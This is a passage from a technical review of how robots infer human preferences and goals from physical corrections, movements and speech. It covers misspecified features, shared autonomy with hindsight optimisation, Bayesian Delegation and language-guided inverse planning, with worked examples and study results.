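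The set of options determines what the robot can learn. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a robot has to reach a goal without dirtying a rug. A demonstration can show that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because they could have led it somewhere else, but a correction can't, because every available correction bends the path and still ends at the goal. If a person wants the cup on a different tray, a robot that uses this model can't learn this from a push.

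The usual model of a push assumes that the person chose it from all possible pushes, so it treats the push as strong evidence of exactly how far the arm should move. Designers can instead treat the push as a comparison, meaning only that the person prefers the altered path to the planned one. This more cautious reading is better for people who push in roughly the right direction and stop when the arm looks acceptable.

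Once the designer has fixed the options, the robot can combine observations by multiplying their probabilities, provided the observations are independent given the weights. In the three-path example, if the robot treats the push from A to B as a comparison, its probability that the laptop matters rises to 0.66. If the person then says they prefer C to A, that probability rises to 0.87. The robot may need a different β for each kind of evidence, since people are probably more consistent when they compare two videos than when they push a robot arm.

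The same approach covers praise and punishment, which Jeon and colleagues model as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected. It also covers the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, but it does not make the calculation easy. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that earlier methods for combining types of feedback needed either advance knowledge of the tasks a person might have in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both are awkward when the person is standing next to the robot, waiting for it to respond.

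### When no feature explains the push

All these methods assume that the right cost function is among the candidates. Suppose somebody pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If the push also brings the cup closer to the table, and the robot does have a feature for the cup's distance from the table, it concludes that the person wants the cup lower. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't prevent this mistake, because the robot only compares its candidate explanations with each other and doesn't consider that they could all be wrong.

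Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, detect the problem from wasted effort. If the person had wanted the cup lower, they would have pushed down. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup a little is a poor way of doing that, so they probably wanted something else. The robot computes the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares it with the actual push u_H:

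β̂ = k / [2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of joint torques. With seven joints and a push whose squared effort is 5, β̂ is 7 if the gentlest equivalent push has a squared effort of 4.5, and about 0.9 if that effort is 1. The robot estimates the rationality parameter from each push instead of fixing it in advance, and takes a low value as a sign that its features don't explain what the person is doing.

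To find out what counts as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded single corrections from 12 people and calculated β̂ with the relevant feature in the robot's list and then without it. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). From these recordings the robot gets a factor p between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when a known feature probably explains the push, and it scales the update:

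θ′ = θ − α p [f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)]

With p = 0.1, the first push in the three-path example would change the weights only from (2, 0) to (1.97, 0.07).

In a second study, 12 people corrected the height or angle of a cup, with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. When the feature was missing, the scaled update left the robot's movement closer to the desired one than the ordinary update did (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two updates did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the scaled update, but they did not feel better understood or think that the robot did the task better. One would expect this, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids making things worse but still doesn't do what the person asked.

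When no cost function explains a person's input well, what the robot should do next depends on its job. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a robot sharing a task with someone should stop and ask for clarification. A robot doing its own job close to a person may do better to discard the correction and carry on. That seems acceptable for a stray bump, but I would be reluctant to do it when someone is pushing the arm away from their face. The arm should still yield to the force, whatever the robot learns from it.

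Asking helps only if the person can supply the missing feature. In one approach, the person guides the arm through a few *feature traces*, movements from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to well away from it. The robot learns a new feature from these traces, adds it to the list, and returns to the correction it couldn't explain. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also presents a method for both detecting a faulty feature list and extending it. People can also describe a missing feature in words.

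The detector makes errors in both directions. In the 2020 work, Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to demonstrations. They asked 12 people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that people were trying to avoid the laptop. More varied demonstrations reduced its confidence.

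False alarms occurred with the height of the cup, which the robot did measure. Its cost function favored lowering the cup to table level immediately and sliding it along, but people lowered it gradually, so the cost function seemed to explain individual demonstrations poorly. All 12 demonstrations together still pointed to the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. Giving the robot more features also makes it harder to detect a missing one, because some combination will fit almost any single push.

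### Correcting learned policies

In many newer robots, a neural network chooses actions directly, as in behavioural cloning, so there is no short list of weights to adjust. A correction instead becomes another training example, showing what the robot should have done in that situation. These examples are valuable because they come from situations that the robot's own mistakes led to.

Training directly on each corrected action assumes that the person performed it well. *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey's 2025 review of his group's research, describes a less demanding approach that treats demonstrations, corrections and preferences all as comparisons. The network is trained to produce actions closer to what the person did than to the alternatives they passed up. This applies the idea behind reward-rational choice to a policy instead of a cost function.

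The review also gives a condition under which teaching brings a robot closer to the right policy. Let e be the difference between the network's current parameters and the right ones, g the gradient of the training loss, and α the step size. An update moves the parameters from θ to θ − αg, so the squared error changes by α²‖g‖² − 2α e · g. The error shrinks if:

α‖g‖² < 2 e · g

The update must therefore point towards the right parameters and not be too large. In the three-path example, if the person's true weights are (2, 2), the first push reduces the distance to them from 2.00 to 1.33, and the second reduces it to 0.85, but a third identical push would increase it to 0.91. A designer can't check the condition directly, since nobody knows the right parameters, but can choose a loss function that satisfies it for a wide range of imperfect corrections.

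Losey's group also tackles a problem with behavioural cloning, which is that the robot can drift into unfamiliar situations. They train the policy so that small departures from familiar states shrink over time instead of growing. In one demonstration, a robot arm trained this way kept hitting an air-hockey puck that arrived at varying speeds and angles.

Researchers are also still studying what counts as a correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) again turns corrections into preferences, with an emphasis on time. Ngui and colleagues treat a person's changes to the surroundings as corrections. This could help with wishes that depend on the scene, like the earlier one about open cups, which a person can't express just by pushing the robot's arm.

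Unintended learning is harder to spot in a network than in a cost function. If the weight on tilt falls after a sideways push, an engineer can see what went wrong. In a network, the same mistake is spread over very many parameters and may go unnoticed until the robot carries a full cup. After a round of corrections, a builder should therefore test the behaviour nobody meant to change as well as the behaviour people corrected.

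## Inferring the goal while the task is under way

Corrections and comparisons show a robot how someone wants a job done, and it can use what it learns on later jobs. But a robot working beside a person also has to work out what the person is doing now. If someone reaches towards two mugs, the robot gains little if it learns which one they want only once they grasp it. It has to guess while the hand is still moving, act on the guess, and revise it as the movement continues.

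Most methods repeat the same steps:

1. *List the goals.* The robot starts with the things the person might be trying to reach and a probability for each.
2. *Score the movement.* For each goal, it works out how efficient the movement so far would be if that were the goal.
3. *Update the belief.* Bayes' rule combines the scores with the starting probabilities.
4. *Act.* The robot helps, keeps out of the way or waits.
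5. *Look again.* The person has moved on by now, so the robot returns to the second step.

### Two mugs

The noisy-rational model gives probabilities for whole trajectories, but here the robot has seen only the start of one. Dragan deals with this by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the person could finish the movement. The cheapest way of finishing usually dominates that sum, which leads to a simple approximation:

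P(movement so far | goal) ≈ exp(−β × excess cost)

The *excess cost* of a goal is the cost of the person's actions so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from where they are now, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the starting point. It measures how far out of their way the person has gone if they are heading for that goal.

Suppose a red mug and a blue mug each cost 10 to reach directly. The hand has spent 4, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.50 for each mug. With β = 1:

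| | Red mug | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | 4 | 4 |
| Cheapest remaining cost | 6.5 | 8 |
| Direct cost from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Excess cost | 0.5 | 2 |
| exp(−excess cost) | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The same movement supports very different conclusions under other assumptions. This table shows the probability of the red mug after the robot has seen it:

| Starting probability of red | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
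|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

If the person has been drinking from the blue mug all morning, 0.20 may be a sensible starting probability for red. With β = 1, the robot is close to undecided after seeing the movement. With β = 3, the movement almost completely outweighs the morning's evidence, which is reasonable only if this person reaches as directly as that value implies.

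The direct cost matters when the goals are at different distances. If the blue mug had been 12 away at the start, the hand's path would have had an excess cost of 0 for blue. The probability of red would be 0.38, even though the hand is nearer to the red mug. A robot that only compared the remaining distances would wrongly favor red.

Suppose both mugs again start 10 away, and the hand moves another 2, leaving it 4.5 from the red mug and 7 from the blue one. The excess costs are now 0.5 and 3, and the probability of red rises to 0.92. These costs cover the whole movement, so the robot has to combine them with the original probability of 0.50. If it started from the updated 0.82, it would count the first part of the movement twice.

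A subtler kind of double counting arises in shared autonomy, where the person and the robot move the same arm. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that a robot that rates the red mug as the most likely goal will move the arm towards it. If the robot then infers the goal from the arm's position, it counts its own help as evidence for the red mug and becomes more confident without any new input from the person. They avoid this by scoring only the person's joystick commands, based on how efficiently each command would move the arm from its current position towards each goal.

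A person can grasp an object in several ways. When predicting the person's goal, the robot considers every possible grasp and gives more weight to the easier ones. When helping, it heads for the grasp that is easiest to reach.

### Waiting for certainty or helping without it

Many systems *predict, then act*. They wait until one goal is likely enough, then help with it. This approach is easy to build and seems cautious, but in a cluttered scene the robot may not become confident until the person has almost finished and there is little left to help with.

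Some actions are useful whatever the goal turns out to be. Suppose a person is steering a robot's gripper towards one of two mugs, which are close together in front of it and each 10 steps away. One step straight ahead leaves 9.1 steps to either mug, while one step towards the red mug leaves 9.0 to red and 9.4 to blue. If the person is equally likely to want either mug, going straight ahead leaves the shorter expected distance, at 9.1 steps compared with 9.2. Once the probability of red passes 0.75, turning towards red is better. A robot that waited for a probability of 0.90 before helping would have done nothing up to that point. If the gripper is directly between the mugs, however, every step towards one is a step away from the other, and the robot has no useful move until the person indicates which mug they want.

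In its general form, this problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a step-by-step decision problem in which the robot cannot observe part of the state. Here it can observe the arm and the mugs but not the person's goal. A solution gives the best action for every possible belief about the goal, accounting for how later observations will change that belief. The robot therefore has to plan over all the inputs the person might give, its responses, the inputs that would follow, and so on. No practical method finds the exact solution for an arm that moves continuously.

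Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called *hindsight optimisation*. It assumes that the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next step. The robot then needs only the cost of each action for each known goal, which it averages over its belief:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the visible state, u is the person's command and a is the robot's action. Q_g is the cost of taking that action now and then doing the best thing for goal g. The comparison of 9.1 with 9.2 was this kind of calculation. With a simple cost based on distance, the system could update its belief and its help 50 times a second.

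The assumption is optimistic, since the robot will usually still be unsure of the goal after its next step. It also means that the robot never acts to gather information, because it always plans as if it will soon know the goal. This does little harm when a person is steering continuously, since every command gives evidence about the goal, but it would be a serious fault if the person gave no evidence unless the robot prompted them.

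### How people took to the help

Javdani and colleagues compared their hindsight method with *blending*, a predict-then-act method that mixes the person's command with the robot's and gives the robot's command more weight as the robot becomes more confident of a single goal. In their first study, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021) with the hindsight method than with blending.

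Participants felt more in control with blending than with the hindsight method (p = 0.007). On a scale from 1 (preferring blending) to 7 (preferring the hindsight method), their average was 2.9, which was not significantly different from neutral. One person acknowledged being a little faster with the hindsight method but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". The recordings suggest why preferences differed. Some people who liked the constant help let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object, while people who preferred blending often steered against it.

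The second task was harder. Participants positioned a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Switching between these control modes is tedious, and people had to do it early to turn the fork downwards. The researchers recruited 23 people and analysed data from 22. Each person tried the two shared methods, steering without help, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself.

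Blending did badly here because the robot could not tell which bite the person wanted until the person had turned the fork. It gave no help for 69% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first become confident enough to help. With the hindsight method, the whole positioning took an average of 18.5 seconds. The robot began by turning the fork and moving towards all the bites, which helped whichever one the person wanted. Eight people never had to switch modes. People succeeded more often with this method than with blending or with no help, and this time they also ranked it above blending (p = 0.006), even though they again felt less in control.

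Full autonomy was fastest, but people on average ranked it below steering without help, though not significantly. One person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With the hindsight method, if the camera's estimate of a bite's position was wrong, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to make the final correction.

In the third study, person and robot worked separately on the same objects. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot stamped them, and the two could not comfortably work on the same box at once. The hindsight robot kept revising its movement. The predict-then-act robot waited until one box had a probability of 50%, chose a different box, and then carried out the stamp without checking again. A third robot stamped the boxes in a random order that it fixed at the start. These are the results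 for 26 of the 28 participants, with ratings out of 7:

| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole task | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Average rating, trials without a collision | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Average rating, trials with a collision | 4.4 | 4.9 | – |

The hindsight robot was the slowest, partly because the other two used a planner that produced faster arm movements. The times therefore do not isolate the effect of how the robots handled uncertainty. People spent less time waiting for the hindsight robot than for the fixed one (0.46 seconds compared with 1.62, p = 0.048), but few would notice a difference of about a second. Their ratings depended on whether a collision had happened, with no separate effect of the method. In this study, the hindsight method could be justified by its safety,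 but not by its speed or people's enjoyment of it.

### Replanning around an inferred goal

A robot can also do well by acting on its best guess if it keeps revising that guess. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this in an online game. They recruited 234 people and analysed data from 196. On each screen, the player and a robot had to visit five or six points as quickly as possible. Either could deal with some points alone, but others needed both to be there at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait.

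Each participant played with three robots. The *fixed* robot worked out the best division of the points at the start and changed it only when the plan broke down. The *reactive* robot replanned whenever the player reached a point. The *predictive* robot replanned while the player was still moving. For half the participants it inferred the next point from the player's movement, and for the other half the software told it which point the player had chosen. All three planned as if the player would make the best possible choices from then on.

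The reactive robot's team finished 0.52 seconds sooner than the fixed robot's. Inferring the goal during the movement saved another 0.47 seconds, and knowing it for certain saved 0.69. People rated the reactive robot 0.72 points higher than the fixed one on seven-point scales, and the one that inferred their goals another 0.91 points higher. Their preference for the robot that inferred their goals grew as they played.

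The robot's inferences were wrong about 27% of the time, but each screen took only about a third of a second longer than with perfect knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick replanning limited the damage. A wrong guess briefly sent the robot the wrong way, but the next observation could correct it. The predict-then-act robot in the gift-wrapping study could not recover like this, because it ignored the person once it had started a stamp. This may explain its collisions better than the 50% threshold does.

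Inferring a person's goal was easier in the game than it would be at a real table. Players only clicked on a point, and the software moved their figure there along a preset curve. The curve made the inference harder than a straight line would have, but players couldn't hesitate, change direction or react to the robot halfway. Liu and colleagues also note that people may prefer the robot to take the lead in work scheduled in advance, as in some factories.

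### Working out who is doing what

When a robot and a person share a list of subtasks, the robot needs to infer how they will divide the work as well as where the person is going next. If the person is fetching plates, the robot could fetch cups or help with the plates. In *Bayesian Delegation*, the robot assigns a probability to each possible *allocation*, which gives every partner a subtask. With two partners and two subtasks, there are four allocations, including two in which both partners work on the same subtask.

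Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, update this belief with the noisy-rational model:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π exp(β × Q)

The product runs over every partner and every time step. Q is the future reward a partner could expect after their action if they were doing the subtask the allocation assigns them. The prior rules out subtasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that would take less time. The robot then chooses the most likely allocation and does its part.

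Suppose the prior gives 0.40 to each way of splitting plates and cups and 0.10 to each way of working together on one of them. The person takes a step that is three times as likely if they are fetching plates. If the robot's own last action fits every allocation equally well, the probabilities become:

| Person | Robot | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | Cups | 0.40 | 0.60 |
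| Cups | Plates | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plates | Plates | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cups | Cups | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The step shows what the person is doing but not whether they want the robot to join them. The robot chooses the cups only because of its prior. It bases its inferences on what both partners have seen and ignores its private knowledge of its own plan, so partners using the method tend to reach similar beliefs without communicating.

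Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated cooks in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. All the cooks in a team used the same method:

| Method | Average steps, two cooks | Average steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updating, but from equal priors | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| No sharing of a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
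| Each cook takes its own quickest subtask | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, a sensible prior helped far more than watching the partner. Updating beliefs helped more with three cooks, and also when a recipe's steps could be done in several orders and neither cook could do every step alone. Cooks that did not update could then get stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put theirs down. When the researchers paired cooks that used different methods, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and updating from equal priors averaged 48.8, almost the same.

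Forty-five people watched six scenes of two simulated cooks and judged what each cook was doing. Their judgements matched the inferences of Bayesian Delegation more closely than those of the other methods. This suggests that the method infers what cooks are doing somewhat as people do, but nobody worked with the system, so the study does not show whether people would enjoy cooking with it. The method also has difficulty detecting when its own part of a joint subtask is over. For example, a simulated cook that has passed lettuce across a counter for chopping does not recognise that it can start something else.

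### Training a classifier instead

All these methods predict how a person would move for each goal, then use those predictions to infer the goal from the movement they observe. A classifier learns to infer the goal directly, from recorded movements and the goals that people turned out to have. Hoffman and colleagues describe one study that recorded 400 reaches towards four object positions and trained several standard classifiers on wrist position. In another study, a neural network used the person's arm posture and the point on the table they were looking at to map where they were likely to put an object down. The robot committed to a location once the prediction was certain enough.

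A classifier does not need a cost function or a value for β. It can pick up habits that no designer would think to write down, such as a turn of the shoulder before a long reach. According to Hoffman and colleagues, neural networks are also more accurate than the basic forms of the step-by-step probabilistic models. But they need a lot of data, and it is difficult to find out why a network made a mistake.

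If somebody puts a third mug on the table, the explicit method needs one more entry in its list, which the cost function can score. But a classifier with one output for each of four positions has no output for a fifth. If the person switches to the blue mug for the day, a designer can change the starting probability in the explicit method, whereas a classifier's predictions reflect the habits of the people in its training data.

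Designers can combine the two approaches. One system that Hoffman and colleagues describe draws possible targets from around the point where the person is looking, simulates a reach to each, and keeps the targets whose simulated reach resembles the actual one. It uses gaze to set the starting probabilities and a model of the arm to score each target. For a shared workspace where objects move, this combination seems the better starting point. A classifier on its own makes more sense at a fixed workstation with the same few targets every day and plenty of recordings to train on.

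### Goals that share their first steps

If the hand moves forward between the mugs and has 6.3 left to each, the probability of red stays at 0.50. That belief is correct, and more of the same evidence will not improve it. If β is too high, however, the robot will treat a wobble as a decision. For example, if the hand drifts slightly, so that 6.3 remains to red and 6.5 to blue, β = 1 gives red a probability of 0.55, but β = 10 gives it 0.88.

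The best-supported remedy, from the feeding study, is for the robot to do whatever helps with all the likely goals. This also works for longer tasks. A salad and a stew both need chopped vegetables, so a robot can fetch the knife before it knows which one the person is making. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot takes on the steps that many recipes share, so that the person's next step is more likely to reveal the recipe.

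### Goals missing from the list

Suppose the person is reaching for a sugar bowl that the robot has not listed as a possible goal. The movement so far has a cost of 4, and reaching the red mug would add 9, while reaching the blue mug would add 11. The excess costs are 3 and 5, so the movement is a poor way of reaching either mug. But the probabilities of the two mugs have to add up to one, and the robot gives the red mug 0.88. It is more confident than it was in the original example, when the person did want the red mug.

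A low best score before rescaling is a warning sign. Here it is 0.05, compared with 0.61 when red was the right answer. A designer could add an entry for "something else" with a fixed score. If that score were 0.14, equivalent to an excess cost of 2, and all three entries started with equal probabilities, "something else" would get a probability of about 0.71 and red only 0.26. The right score depends on how indirectly people normally reach, so the designer would have to set it from recordings.

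Recent systems instead try to make the list of possible goals more flexible. *GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) generates possible destinations for a mobile robot from its map as it drives, adding and removing them as new areas come into view. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats shared autonomy as a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. Its tests included a scene unlike those the system had prepared for. Of 12 users, 11 preferred it to the alternatives, and the other preferred to steer without help. Users found that one rival "often resisted their inputs" and that another, CASPER, which uses a vision-language model to infer what the operator wants, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Both complaints describe working with a robot that is confident about the wrong goal. Systems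 that describe goals in open-ended language tackle the same problem.

### Goals that change midway

A person may reach for the red mug, notice that it is dirty and turn to the blue one. By then the robot may be so confident in red that its belief is slow to change. Suppose the probability of red has reached 0.9999, and each new observation is five times as likely if the person wants blue as it is if they want red. The robot needs six such observations before blue becomes the more likely goal.

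The usual remedy is to allow for a change of mind before every observation:

P(goal now) = Σ P(goal now | previous goal) × b(previous goal)

With a 5% chance of switching at each step, as in van der Spaa and colleagues' clothes-hanger robot, the robot in the example needs only two observations. But it also becomes easier to mislead. A single odd movement now lowers the probability of red from 0.9999 to 0.79, so a robot that acts on small changes in its belief may switch back and forth between the mugs.

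In longer tasks, the robot must also work out which past actions are still relevant. If somebody abandons a smoothie for a fruit parfait, the berries on the counter are still useful but the running blender is not. Ghose and colleagues argue that earlier methods handle this badly because they either keep the whole history or rely on the last few actions. Their robot keeps several candidate histories, each a subset of the person's actions. As long as at least one could belong to a known recipe, the robot assumes that the goal has not changed. When none fits, it concludes that the person has switched. It then discards past actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the latest one all fit a single recipe. It keeps up to three such histories and picks an action that does well across them.

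They tested this with simulated cooks on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. The cooks switched recipe once, at a random point, and in one condition also made mistakes in 10% of their steps. The robot settled on the new recipe sooner than a Bayesian filter that allows for switching but looks only at the latest action, and the team wasted fewer steps. When the cook never switched, both methods settled on the recipe at about the same point, roughly halfway through.

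In the only trial on a physical robot, one of the researchers played the cook, so it is little more than a demonstration. The cook began a berry smoothie, then poured yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the switch to a parfait and helped make it, while the Bayesian filter did not detect the switch until the last step. The method requires a complete list of recipes, strict turn-taking, and no repeated actions. Each robot action took 2 to 5 seconds to compute. A recipe missing from the list would look like a change of mind, since no history fits in either case.

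For continuous movement, Contreras and colleagues train a neural network to detect when a person switches targets, using the last three seconds of motion. When it detects a switch, the Bayesian update gives less weight to the target previously judged most likely if recent motion supports another. The training data came from 175,000 simulated trajectories, in which a language model chose each new target from a list of feasible ones and gave a reason. On test data, the detector caught 96.9% of switches between destinations and 99.1% of switches between objects within half a second. These figures do not count false alarms, which would make the robot's help swing between targets.

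The detector's main benefit was that it helped the system identify the target sooner. On an existing simulated dataset, the older version already ranked the right object first at the moment of contact in 99 of 100 trials, and the new version did so in all 100. In 20 recordings of a real robot arm, the new version settled on the right target earlier in 13, and the average gain across all 20 was 1.73 seconds. That is long enough for an arm to get out of the way or start to help. But the operators in those recordings were not responding to help from the new system, so the results don't show how much earlier identification would improve their work with the robot.

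## Learning what people want from what they say

Someone who switches from the red mug to the blue one can say "the blue one, actually" so that the robot doesn't have to detect the change itself. Talking takes less effort than pushing the robot's arm, and words can refer to things that haven't happened yet. But people leave out much of what they mean, so the robot still has to infer the rest. What it infers depends on what kind of information it takes the words to be.

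The sentence "Put the coffee down away from the laptop" has at least four readings:

| Reading | What the robot takes from the sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A command | An action to carry out now | Puts the cup on the nearest clear spot |
| A description of the goal | The cup should end up on the table, clear of the laptop | Plans any route to such a spot |
| Evidence about the cost function | People who say this usually dislike coffee near electronics | Raises the weight on closeness to the laptop |
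| A pointer to the features that matter | Distance from the laptop matters here, and the other objects don't | Looks to demonstrations to find out how much it matters |

A robot that uses only the second reading could swing the cup over the keyboard on its way to a spot that fits the words exactly. The last two readings also help with later jobs, because the robot learns something about the person from them.

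### From parsing commands to scoring them

Early work concentrated on commands. In 2011, Stefanie Tellex and colleagues introduced *generalized grounding graphs*, where *grounding* means connecting words to things in the physical world. The method let a robotic forklift follow commands in everyday language, such as an order to move a pallet onto a truck. It split the sentence into phrases, built a probability model with the same structure as the sentence, and searched for the objects, places and actions that best fitted all the phrases together.

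Other researchers translated commands into formal languages that can state, for example, that one condition must always hold and another must eventually be met. As Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, this helps guarantee safe behaviour, but such languages are unintuitive to ordinary users and can express far less than speech. Learned methods were often tied to one task or setting.

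Large language models let robots handle a much wider vocabulary. They also supply everyday knowledge, such as which ingredients a cake needs, so researchers began using them to turn requests into plans. But a plan doesn't indicate how likely the robot is to have understood the person. To judge that, a designer can use the model to estimate how likely someone with a particular wish would be to say those words.

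### Words in Bayes' rule

This probability enters Bayes' rule in the same way as the probability of a movement. If a stands for the person's actions and u for what they said, then:

P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(u | g)

The formula assumes that actions and words are independent once the goal g is known. Suppose a person walks towards the kettle and says "Can you get the milk?" They may be making tea, coffee or soup, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. With invented probabilities:

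| | Tea | Coffee | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of walking to the kettle | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of asking for milk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Belief from the walk alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Belief from the words alone | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Belief from both | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The words make soup unlikely and the walk makes coffee less likely, so together they favour tea much more strongly than either does alone.

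The difficulty is to get P(u | g) for any sentence a person might say. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, break it into steps. Their method, CLIPS, assumes that a person's speech comes about like this:

1. The person has a goal and plans what both partners should do to reach it. The plan follows the noisy-rational model.
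2. When the person speaks, they have the next part of the plan in mind. CLIPS runs the plan forward and keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key.
3. They mention only a few of these actions, because long instructions take effort.
4. They put the chosen actions into words. A language model, prompted with examples of commands and matching sentences, estimates how likely this wording is.

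Several commands c could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up their probabilities:

P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | plan)

The language model only has to judge wording. A conventional planner works out which actions each goal requires, given where the doors and keys are.

The robot must also avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. If it has stood still, for example, it might conclude that the person has a goal they need no help with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore updated the robot's belief using only the person's words and actions. Javdani and colleagues scored only the person's joystick commands for a similar reason.

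The robot then chooses its action much as in hindsight optimisation, so it never acts just to find out the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest letting the robot ask clarifying questions.

### What the combination achieved

They tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid game and 25 in a simulated household. In the game, a person wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors, and the robot can fetch keys or open doors. The household tasks included laying a table and preparing ingredients. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS:

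| Method | Game: true goal | Game: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal instructions | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |

The literal robot in the game chose the quickest way to satisfy the words. Another version picked at random among the objects that fitted the words, and it did about as badly.

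Some of the problems show where the gains came from. In one, the person asked for a red key but needed two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetched both. In another, the person asked the robot to open a red door without saying which of two they meant, and CLIPS chose the one that led to both of the gems the person might want. In a household problem, the person put out three plates and asked for "the forks and knives" without saying how many, but the number could be inferred from the plates.

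The researchers also had 100 people judge problems from the game, with 50 judgements for each problem. On average, people gave the true goal a probability of 0.67. The probabilities CLIPS gave to the possible goals correlated with the average human judgements at 0.93, and its choices of how to help at 0.96. The correlations for GPT-4V, which saw only the final picture and the instruction, were 0.10 and 0.11, but GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the comparison has little bearing on current models.

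The results are strong evidence that words and actions are worth combining, but the conditions favoured the method. The researchers wrote the problems to contain ambiguities that context could resolve. When the robot helped, its simulated partner generally followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes people have. CLIPS also has to consider every possible goal, which is easy with four gems but much harder in a real kitchen.

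The same reasoning can help when the robot mishears. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind*, use the person's likely goal to interpret speech distorted by background noise, accents or mispronunciation. For example, someone laying a table is more likely to have said "forks" than "corks".

### Using words to narrow the cost function

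CLIPS infers which goal a person has. Language can also help the robot learn how the person wants the goal reached when demonstrations leave this unclear. For example, a person might guide the robot's arm along a curve that avoids the laptop but passes close to their own body. If they say "stay away from the laptop", the robot learns that they wanted to avoid the laptop rather than keep the arm close to themselves.

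*Masked IRL* uses language as a pointer to features. Its robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the positions and rotations in the scene. With few demonstrations, a neural network can easily base its reward on numbers that don't matter. The method limits this in three steps:

1. *Clarify the instruction.* A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person says "stay away" and the demonstration bends around the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". If several objects fit, it can return several instructions.
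2. *Make a mask.* A language model marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to the instruction.
3. *Fit the reward.* The robot fits a reward to the demonstrations with the maximum-entropy method, plus a penalty if the reward depends on irrelevant numbers.

The penalty adds random noise to one number at a time and measures how much the reward changes:

L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

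Here m_j is the mask for number j and s is the state. The sum runs over the numbers and the states in the demonstrations. If the person's position is irrelevant and changing it moves the reward from 2.0 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.6. If changing the laptop's position has the same effect, there is no penalty, because the mask for the laptop is 1. The network therefore learns to ignore the person's position but can still use the laptop's.

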